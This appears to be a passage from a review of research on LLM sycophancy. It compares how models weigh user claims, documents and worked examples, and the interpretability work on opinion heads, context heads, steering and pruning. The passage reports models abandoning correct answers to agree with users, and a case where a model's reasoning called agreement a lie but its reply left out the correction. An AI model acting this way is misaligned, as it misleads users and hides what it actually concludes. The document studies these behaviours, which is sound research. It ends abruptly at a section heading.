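Here p is the probability that the model answers correctly. P is 1 if the model gets the question right with no outside claim, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the prompt includes a user's claim, and C_U is 1 if that claim is correct. D and C_D are the same indicators for the document. A wrong claim from the user changes the log-odds of a correct answer by δ_U, and a correct one by δ_U + β_U.

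Raising e to the power of a change in log-odds gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, having already learned the answer multiplied the odds of a correct reply by about 70. A correct document claim multiplied them by 10.5 and a correct user claim by 7.9, which is 0.75 times the document's figure.

This ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, meaning that the document had more influence. It averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. Post-training made the models favor documents more, lowering the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Post-trained Qwen3 models averaged 0.80 when they reasoned before answering and 0.89 when they did not.

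The ratio compares only how much correct claims help. But documents were also more persuasive than users when they were wrong, since models abandoned a correct answer more often when a document contradicted it than when a user did.

Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts a correct claim at least half the time when its own answer is wrong, but keeps its own correct answer less than half the time when the claim is wrong. Depending on the questions and the source of the claim, 67 to 96 percent of the models were impressionable. Most of the models therefore had trouble telling correct claims from wrong ones, whoever made them.

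The "documents" were only sentences with a source attached. A typical pair was "The answer is bank, documents say" and "The answer is bank, I assume." The user sounds less certain, which could explain part of the preference on the common-sense questions. It explains less on the math problems, where users said things like "I calculate", yet the ratio for these simple sentences was about the same (0.84, against 0.85 on the common-sense questions). When the researchers rewrote the claims to include details from the question, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.99, so it hardly mattered who made the claim. A preference this sensitive to wording may not carry over to the pages a search system retrieves.

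Post-training reduced the user's influence relative to the document's, which still counts against one simple account of sycophancy. If post-training mainly taught models to please users, the user's relative influence should have grown. However, both sources could have gained influence in absolute terms, and these users made a single mild remark instead of pressing their case.

### How a user phrases a belief

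Du and colleagues tested whether the phrasing of a false claim affects how persuasive it is. Their benchmark, EoBench, contains 3,462 false claims, each phrased in 19 ways, from plain statements to poetry and sarcasm. A model counted as persuaded that London is the capital of France, for example, only if it said "yes" when asked about London and "no" when asked about Paris. The researchers tested each model only on facts it knew, and included the 16 open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, that gave enough valid answers.

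Some phrasings were reliably more persuasive than average:

- speaking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- giving a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- using formal language
- citing an authority
- asking the model to suppose that the claim is true
- making an emotional appeal

The least persuasive were counterfactuals, reports of somebody else's belief, tentative claims and questions.

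Part of this ranking makes sense if models treat claims as evidence. "London might be the capital" is weaker evidence than a statement attributed to a reference book, and a brother's belief is weaker still if the user doesn't endorse it. But a claim doesn't become more reliable when the user speaks as if to a child or insists on it emotionally. Going along with a supposition need not be a mistake, because a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" may want the model to reason from that premise.

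Instruction-tuned models generally followed users' claims less often than their base versions did. In several pairs, the difference was largest for claims that varied in how certain the speaker sounded. Qwen3-8B was an exception, following the claims 18 points more often after tuning. Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed the claims less often than smaller ones.

### What a long history adds

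A user's belief can also reach a model from an earlier conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. Some prompts included the whole conversation. Others included notes from one of three commercial memory systems, which extract short statements from past conversations and add them to later prompts.

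On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 replaced a correct answer with the one the misconception supported at a rate of 1.1 percent when it had the whole conversation and 2.6 to 3.7 percent when it used the memory systems. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7 percent with the conversation and 18 to 41 percent with the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the moral questions rose from 1.6 to 40.2 percent when notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems, replaced the conversation.

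The memory systems seem to do this by storing the user's belief without the assistant's correction, which leaves the model unable to take the correction into account. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or criticized the misconception made almost no difference on moral questions, but the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent if the user had accepted the criticism. On moral questions, the model might also treat the stored belief as a statement of the user's values, which the user could want it to respect.

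Accurate notes also corrected many wrong answers. Bensal and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism produces both effects, but the corrections don't show whether that mechanism is agreement or trust. A model that tends to agree with its user will also adopt the user's correct beliefs.

Real chat histories also affect advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, who averaged 90 queries each. They had models respond to accounts of personal disputes and measured how often the reply found no fault with the person asking. Adding a short profile drawn from the history raised this kind of agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1.

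Two weeks of unrelated queries give little evidence about who was at fault in a dispute, so the models are unlikely to be agreeing more because they updated on evidence. A habit of agreeing is a more likely explanation, though perhaps not for every model. Agreement in Llama 4 Scout rose by 15 percent even when the added conversation was synthetic rather than from a real user, so a long prompt may be enough to change its behavior.

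### Agreeing, believing or obeying

A model with a habit of agreeing should agree more when the user seems to want agreement more. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, a judge model scored how firmly each reply held to the correct position. The score fell after 44 percent of messages that appealed to emotion, 20 percent of those that used faulty logic and 22 percent of those that simply disagreed. Emotional appeals add no evidence on factual questions such as how stoplights detect cars. However, the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's scores were already falling. The figures also include conversations about stereotypes.

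The models' written reasoning is further evidence that they agreed without believing the user's claim. Another model checked whether the correct fact still appeared in the reasoning at the moment of collapse. It did in 83 percent of cases for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half for Claude Sonnet 5. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek called agreement a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. Most other cases may be less clear, since a model can mention a fact in its reasoning even if it has come to consider it improbable.

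Excessive trust in claims explains the three-source results better than a tendency to agree with the user, because the models followed documents even more readily than they followed users. The two tendencies probably coexist. Trust seems to matter more when a prompt contains one short claim, and agreement when a user keeps pressing or shows distress. Experiments that change only the source of a claim, or only who will read the answer, can distinguish the two more clearly.

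A third possible explanation is that the models are following instructions, and many of these tests can't rule it out. Koneru's users asked for a rating that matched their opinion, the engineering student asked where the mistake was, and "Remember that London is the capital of France" is a command. A model trained to follow instructions might comply with all three without trusting the user or seeking approval. Repeating Koneru's experiment without "Please rate it accordingly" would show how much of the effect comes from the request.

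## What happens inside the network during each conflict

A model that answers "Sydney" might be copying a word from the prompt, deferring to its user or following an instruction, and researchers often can't tell which from the reply alone. So they also measure and alter the network's internal activity while it answers.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model represents each position in the text, roughly each word, as a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

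new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the *residual stream*. The attention part of a layer has several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Information can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the residual stream at that position. The difference between two words' logits is the log-odds between them.

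The *logit lens* applies this scoring step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. It shows at which layer an answer becomes readable in this form. But it misses information held in other forms and can't prove that later layers use what it reveals.

In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user states an opinion, then copy part of the network's activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied activity carries information about that difference, and this information affects the answer.

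*Ablation* switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If the answer changes, the model was using the component, though perhaps for an unrelated function. The component may still matter if the answer stays the same, because other components can sometimes compensate for its loss.

### How a document competes with a stored fact

Much of a language model's knowledge seems to be stored in its feed-forward layers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports the view that these layers work as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the incoming vector acts as the key and the layer adds the information associated with that key.

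Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how knowledge learned in training competes with a false sentence in the prompt. For example, they told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model had learned, and mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads.

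Ablating early feed-forward layers had a large effect on the answer, while ablating late ones had little or none. At the final position, attention in the middle and late layers mattered most. The researchers concluded that early feed-forward layers enrich the words of the prompt with associated facts, and that attention heads later carry an answer to the final position.

They then stopped the final position from drawing on particular words. Information about the question reached that position first, followed by the candidate answers. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore also helps the model recall the truth, because it mentions France.

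When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. It did so by copying "Paris" from the prompt instead of recalling it from the word "France". Stored knowledge presumably still influenced which of the two cities it copied.

Attention heads can recall facts as well as copy information from the prompt, so recall is not confined to feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the final position. One of them can also map some country names to their capital cities by itself.

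### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that favor one source over the other. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output directly raised the logit of the stored capital relative to the false capital in the prompt. They used the term "memory heads" for those that consistently favored the stored capital and "in-context heads" for those that favored the one in the prompt.

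They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed and slightly weakened its contribution. The share of answers naming the false capital rose from 26 to 86 percent, and the share naming the stored capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of answers naming the stored capital only to 50 percent.

The memory head seems to supply knowledge about places rather than act as a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words. When the researchers made the same change on a broader set of facts, answers from memory and from context both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

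Jin and colleagues removed larger groups of heads from eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. With context heads removed, the models gave the capital they had memorized 93.7 percent of the time on average, up from 49.7 percent. With memory heads removed instead, they gave the capital stated in the prompt 88.8 percent of the time, up from 50.3 percent. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory had the opposite of the intended effect, reducing its memorized answers from 59.2 to 12.5 percent, while removing context heads raised them to 97.9 percent.

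Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals, but removing them also worked on other facts, though often less well. With LLaMA2-7B, the share of stored answers about official languages rose from 18.8 to 73.7 percent. Jin's other facts were also geographical, covering languages, countries and continents, which may explain why the method transferred here but not in Yu's study. On general questions with retrieved passages, the improvement averaged 6.2 percent. Jin and colleagues did not test what else the models lost when the heads were removed.

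### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's effect can reverse when the document changes, so a "memory head" or "context head" may not have a fixed job. They ablated heads in Gemma-2b, first with a single false sentence about a capital and then with a coherent passage making the same claim. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the single-sentence test.

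| Head removed | Change with one sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With one sentence, all four heads were holding the document's answer back. With the passage, two of them were supporting it.

A head's output depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so the same head may pass on "Warsaw" in one prompt and "London" in another. Removing a head also changes the input to every later layer, so the effect of removing several heads isn't the sum of their separate effects. With coherent passages, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 after the most effective intervention, 0.24 after the top three and only 0.14 after the top ten.

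Some heads keep their roles across different prompts. Jin's head removals also worked when a language model had rewritten the false sentences as longer documents, increasing the share of questions to which LLaMA2-7B gave the document's answer from 4.0 to 73.4 percent. Li and colleagues could also steer models reliably, but only by selecting heads whose effects were in the same direction in every kind of prompt they tried. A label such as "memory head" is best read as describing what a head does in the prompts on which researchers tested it.

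### A direction that controls reliance on the prompt

Even if many heads carry both kinds of information, a simpler signal could determine which kind the model uses. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using pairs of prompts with the same false sentence and question. One prompt in each pair told the model to ignore the context, and the other told it to use only the context, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the instruction.

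The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 until they followed these instructions with 85 to 95 percent accuracy. They then patched activations between the paired runs to find the layers that affected which source the model used. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that largely determined this choice.

A direction is a fixed vector u of length 1. If h is the residual stream at some position, its coordinate along u is the dot product u·h. Researchers can set that coordinate to a chosen value c, leaving everything else in the vector unchanged:

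new h = h + (c − u·h)u

One value of c makes the model answer from the prompt, and another makes it answer from memory. Models that followed the two instructions better had more clearly separated values along this direction.

The direction came from fine-tuned models, but it also worked in the original instruction-tuned and base models, on prompts that didn't mention which source to use. This suggests that fine-tuning used something already present rather than created it. The result is also consistent with heads switching roles, since a signal in the residual stream can change what later heads contribute.

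The experiment shows that changing this one coordinate can control which of two sources the model uses, but not that models normally set the coordinate according to how reliable a document is.

*Memory vs. Context?* applied the logit lens to all 31 of its models, averaging over 500 prompts in each condition. In every family, the stored and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. But the logit lens detects answers only once they are ready for output, so the cause of the separation may lie in earlier layers.

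### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such an earlier cause of sycophancy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B three versions of each four-option science question. In one example, the correct answer is (D), helium.

| Version | What changes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | (D), helium |
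| With an opinion | The user says "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B), hydrogen |
| Labels swapped | Helium becomes option (B) | (B), helium |

The last two versions both change the model's answer from D to B, but the model is right in the third. Comparing them separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer.

The researchers patched the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. Let Δ be the log-odds of the original letter over the new one. The effect of the patch is

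recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ before patching)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

With swapped labels, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. With an opinion in the prompt, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. So the opinion had reached the final position about five layers before the answer, in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

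Chen and colleagues next patched individual heads. They found a small group before layer 17 that mattered when the user stated an opinion but mattered little when the labels were swapped. They call these *opinion heads*. The heads that mattered in later layers were largely the same in both tests, so they appear to retrieve answers whether or not the user states an opinion.

Patching the four most influential opinion heads reduced agreement from 100 to 13.5 percent. Agreement started at 100 percent because the test used only questions on which the opinion had changed a correct answer, about a third of those Llama could otherwise answer reliably. Ablating (switching off) a single opinion head raised accuracy in the presence of an opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. Ablating a few removed most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy.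 In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

### What the opinion heads carry

To test whether the opinion heads simply copy the letter "B", Chen and colleagues had the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same. The overlap was also eight of ten for questions without lettered options, and for conversations where the user objected only after the model had answered correctly.

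The opinion heads seem to carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", rather than the answer itself. Later heads apparently use this reference to find the answer in the prompt. When the researchers patched an opinion head's output from one question into an unrelated question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they did the same with an answer-retrieval head.

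When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Some of the other six had reduced agreement when the user named an answer, but made the model more likely to change its answer when the user only expressed doubt. Their outputs contained information about the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they work by suppressing it. This evidence comes mainly from Llama, because Gemma changed its answer so rarely when the user only expressed doubt that there were just 12 usable examples, too few to analyze.

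Post-training strengthened machinery for handling stated opinions that was already partly present in the base model. Chen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B using the unattributed statement "The answer is (B)", because "I" has no fixed referent for a base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions. The tuned model's ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model, while the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed.

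This result gives some support to both readings of sycophancy. Pretraining alone, where there is no user to please, produced heads that pass on a stated answer, which fits the updating reading. Post-training then strengthened these heads, as the approval reading would predict. But training a model to use whatever its prompt contains might also strengthen them, so we can't tell from the increase alone what caused it.

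### Whether the opinion overrides a fact already retrieved

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, described sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. They applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. The two runs began to diverge around layers 16 to 19, and by layer 19 the user's answer was ahead.

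This timing is close to Chen's, but "override" may be the wrong word, because the correct answer never built up a strong lead in the runs with an opinion. Chen's patching experiment suggests this is because the opinion is already present when retrieval begins, so the model retrieves the user's answer instead of replacing a correct one.

Wang and colleagues also patched activity at layer 32, which reduced agreement in one direction and induced it in the other. Layer 32 is the last layer of this model, so replacing its output comes close to replacing the answer. The result can't locate the source of the agreement. (The paper is also inconsistent about where the two runs differ most, giving layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another.)

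Their behavioral results are more informative. Across seven models, presenting the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points within any model. Attributing the belief to a third person instead of the user reduced agreement by an average of 13.6 points. A model that weighed claims by their reliability should have responded strongly to expertise and very little to grammatical person.

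Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has a weak effect because the model doesn't represent it. Their evidence is that the three levels of expertise overlapped in a simplified map of the network's activity. But such maps show only the dimensions along which activity varies most. The model could represent expertise in a dimension the map left out, or represent it without using it.

### Several modes of sycophancy

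Opinion heads and the heads involved in bare doubt suggest that factual sycophancy has more than one mechanism. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) instead divides sycophancy by motive. It tested Gemma-2 on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with four system prompts. Three described a personality that agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral.

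From the text of the replies alone, a language model identified the condition correctly only 57.8 percent of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity identified the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Changing that activity affected the output most at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance.

The prompts told the model which personality to adopt, so the classifier may partly have detected those instructions. When the personality prompts were removed and only the situation differed, a classifier still separated the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy. But situations that invite flattery also differ in wording from those that threaten conflict, so this test doesn't fully rule out that the classifier was detecting differences in the text.

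According to the paper's abstract, the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed findings point mostly to shared heads, with specialized ones only for warmth. Removing the directions that distinguished the modes changed the model's behavior by less than 7 percent. The experiment shows that a model can represent different styles of agreement, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary sycophancy comes in these three forms. It also gives no reason to equate any of them with Chen's opinion heads.

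### How worked examples take effect

The best-known mechanism for learning from a prompt is the *induction head*. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the "B" after the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the word that came before it.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes six lines of evidence from Olsson and colleagues that induction heads are a main mechanism of in-context learning. One is that the heads appear during training just when the ability to learn from the prompt rises sharply. The evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones.

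An induction head can copy a label when a review repeats, but a flipped-label test uses new reviews. The model has to recognize that a new review is favorable and identify the label the examples give to favorable reviews. Some heads seem to carry this kind of general information. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. Adding that representation while the model processed a prompt without examples could make it perform the task.

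Attention heads can pass on a wrong pattern from the examples in a prompt as well as a correct one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites work by Halawi and colleagues that found heads that promote wrong answers after misleading examples.

Simple copying also fails to explain some results with documents. In *Memory vs. Context?*, placing irrelevant text between the false sentence and the question made Pythia-2.8B favor the false capital over 90 percent of the time. When the same text came before the false sentence, leaving that sentence right next to the question, the rate was only 40.7 percent. A mechanism that favored recent text should have produced the reverse. Chen and colleagues likewise found that none of their ten opinion heads met the standard criteria for an induction head.

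### The neurons that respond to false rules

In *When Context Misleads*, Li and colleagues studied how examples of a false rule affect the answer inside the Qwen3-4B base model. They compared each full prompt with a version that kept the stated rule and the question but left out the examples. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, that were more active with the examples and directly favored the false rule's answer.

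The researchers selected the neurons using 486 of the benchmark's false rules and tested them on 209 others. In the test, they kept the examples in the prompt but reset the selected neurons to the activity they had without examples. If the examples influence the model through these neurons, the reset should move the model toward the real answer.

| Neurons reset | Change in log-odds toward the real answer | Resulting change in odds |
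|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| Top 20 | 0.047 | 4.8% |
| Top 50 | 0.069 | 7.2% |

The effect grew with the number of neurons and was larger than for random sets from the same layers, but it was very small. A change of 0.069 would raise a model's chance of giving the real answer from 50 percent to about 52 percent. Even the three highest-ranked neurons changed in a consistent direction on only 60 to 63 percent of the rules. By contrast, removing the examples from the prompt had a large effect on the Qwen3 models' answers.

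Most of the examples' influence must therefore act through other parts of the network, probably including attention heads and earlier layers. Li and colleagues call the pathway "partially concentrated" and don't claim that these neurons are specific to in-context learning. The examples also make the prompt longer and change its format, so some of the neurons may be responding to those changes.

### Why a shared late stage is weak evidence

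In all three conflicts, researchers have found activity in the later layers that favors one answer over the other.

| Source of the conflict | Model studied | Earlier stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Information about the question reaches the final position | Heads deliver an answer, mainly in layers 24 to 48 |
| User's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | The opinion reaches the final position around layer 12 | Heads retrieve an answer from layer 17 |
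| Examples of a false rule | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Not located | The leading candidate neurons lie in the last few layers |

Late layers would be expected to play a part in each conflict, because any answer, whether it comes from a fact, a document or a user, has to become readable at the final position before the model can give it. In Chen's label-swapping test, the late heads that produced the sycophantic answer also produced the correct answer when no user had expressed an opinion. Li and colleagues searched for neurons only in the last 12 layers, so they could not have found an early stage.

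A common cause would have to appear earlier, in the components that bring a claim to the final position or determine how much it influences the answer. The known early components do not match well. Opinion heads carry references to an answer named by the user, bare doubt mostly involves other heads, and the memory head in Pythia promotes place names. But these comparisons span different models and tasks, and researchers cannot simply look up which Llama head, if any, corresponds to a Pythia head. Testing for a shared cause requires keeping the model and questions the same and changing only the source of the claim.

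Most of this research also used small open models, because looking inside a network requires access to its weights. The largest in the 31-model study had 32 billion parameters, and most of the experiments that altered a network's activity used models with 13 billion or fewer. These experiments also examined the network just before it gave a short answer. A model that reasons first writes hundreds of words before answering, and each word becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the decisive step may occur during the reasoning, well before the point they examined.

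## Experiments that test for a shared mechanism

If the same mechanism makes a model accept users' false claims and accept corrections from reliable documents, models that do more of one should also do more of the other. An intervention that weakens one behavior should weaken the other, and both should depend on many of the same weights.

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Two behaviors can vary together because some models are less likely to change any of their answers. An intervention can weaken both behaviors by damaging the model overall. The behaviors can also share weights that only do something routine, such as processing the question. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), about a third of the 32 attention heads most closely tied to truthfulness in Gemma-3 were also among the 32 most closely tied to sycophancy. Yet steering the model toward truthfulness made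 its answers more accurate and barely affected how often it gave in to users, while steering against sycophancy made it give in less often and barely affected its accuracy.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* borrows a standard from cognitive science for showing that two behaviors have separate mechanisms. The standard, called *double dissociation*, requires researchers to impair each behavior while leaving the other intact. Impairing only one is weaker evidence because the other may just be harder to disrupt.

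### One false claim from several sources

Shapira and colleagues looked for all three kinds of evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that Llama-3.3-70B rated most likely.

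In one experiment, the claim stayed the same while its source changed. The user stated it as their own belief or attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources, or a lookup tool returned it. Models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user, which approval-seeking alone would not explain. They also followed the user more often than an unnamed third party. This could reflect slight approval-seeking, but a secondhand answer from a stranger may also be slightly weaker evidence.

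Most models followed a tool's answer nearly as often when the user reported it as when the tool returned it. The appearance of evidence therefore mattered more than the channel it came through, and users can make a wrong answer much more persuasive by saying that a tool produced it.

In another test, the prompt said that a source was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the formula used earlier now has nine wrong options instead of three. A source with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the option it names, against any other single option, by 9r/(1 − r), which is 2.25 at 20 percent, 9 at 50 percent and 81 at 90 percent. Even the 20 percent source therefore deserves a little weight, though less than 2.25 implies, because the researchers picked options that attract mistakes. The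 models moved in the right direction, but the test does not show whether they moved by the right amount.

The researchers also had a source and the user endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt, and swapped the two answers to balance the comparison. When models changed their answers, they adopted the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

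### A private grader in place of the user

A model that agrees in order to please its user should agree less when the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. They told the models in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness.

Models might have ignored these instructions, so the researchers added a second decision to some prompts. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the better choice depended on who would see the response. This check and comprehension questions confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that information.

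The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This is good evidence that the model was not adjusting its agreement to its audience. It is much weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, because a habit learned in post-training could operate whether or not anyone was watching. Both prompts also said that approval would not affect the score, which may have removed a reason to please the user.

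### Less sycophancy, less updating

To compare sycophancy with useful updating, Shapira and colleagues added questions that models first answered incorrectly and had the user or a credible source name the right answer. In this comparison, described earlier, Claude Opus 5 resisted suggestions from both far more often than Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also distinguished less between credible sources and users, with a gap of 6 points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

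Firmer first answers could explain the difference between those two models, so the researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, which holds such differences fixed. They used two system prompts that mentioned only the user. One told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. The other was more assertive and included the instruction "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." They also tried activation steering in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

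When these methods made a model follow its user less, they usually also made it follow credible sources less. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

However, the source's claim often appeared in the user's message. An instruction to examine the user's claims could therefore also apply to the user's report that a professor agrees. The prompts may have made the model rely less on everything the user wrote, including quotations, without affecting how it would treat a document from a search system.

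### How the researchers chose 1,000 weights

In the causal test, which uses no instructions, Shapira and colleagues searched the same two open models for weights that support sycophancy, pruned them (set them to zero), and checked what else changed.

The researchers first collected 512 sycophantic responses from each model. The user had named a wrong option in half of these and had only doubted the right one in the other half. A second set of 512 examples contained ordinary factual questions and general requests, with no user opinions. Neither set contained a claim from an outside source, so the selection did not target how the models respond to such claims.

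Every weight then received two scores. Let ℓ = −log p be the loss on a whole response. Setting a weight w to zero changes this loss by approximately −w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w over the sycophantic responses

preservation score = average of |w × ∂ℓ/∂w| over the ordinary responses

If a weight is 0.02 and ∂ℓ/∂w = −5 on a sycophantic response, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, making that response about 10 percent less likely. The preservation score does not depend on the direction of the change, because any large change to an ordinary response is unwelcome.

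The researchers protected the weights with the highest preservation scores, 0.005 percent of each matrix. From the rest, they zeroed the 1,000 that ranked highest for pruning, or about one weight in ten million. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices.

### What pruning did to sycophancy

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The first four rows give the share of answers the model changed under the user's influence, and the last two give its accuracy on general knowledge.

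| Test | Original | Pruned | Random pruning | "Consider first" prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 55.0 |
| New dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 24.7 | 43.2 | 51.8 |
| User objects after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 83.2 |
| User argues for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
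| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 45.0 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 21.6 |

Pruning reduced sycophancy in every test, including those with kinds of pressure that the researchers had not used to select the weights. The "consider first" prompt often reduced it further, but had little effect when the user supplied an argument. The prompt also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on questions that contained no user opinion. Steering hardly reduced sycophancy and seriously hurt performance on TriviaQA.

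In Qwen2.5-7B, pruning lowered the rate on new questions from 51.3 to 29.4 percent, while neither prompt brought it below 43 percent. The pruned model lost 3.6 points on MMLU and 3.7 on a programming test, but most of its other scores stayed within two points of the original.

### What pruning did to corrections

Pruning also made both models less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds in the direction it supported, before and after pruning.

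| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer when the model was wrong | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Names a wrong answer when the model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
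| Doubts the model's right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

Each kind of claim lost about the same proportion of its influence whether it came from the user or a source. When Llama had been wrong and the claim named the right answer, the loss was 50 percent for users and 53 percent for sources. If the weights served only agreement with users, the influence of sources should not have changed.

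Pruning also made the models less responsive to useful corrections. Llama's response to right answers fell proportionally more than its response to wrong ones, the opposite of what a developer would want. In Qwen, the response to wrong answers fell proportionally more.

Expressions of doubt lost only 11 to 17 percent of their influence on Llama. This fits Chen's finding that, in the same model, bare doubt works partly through heads other than the opinion heads. So the mechanism may vary somewhat even within factual sycophancy.

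### How much the weights overlap

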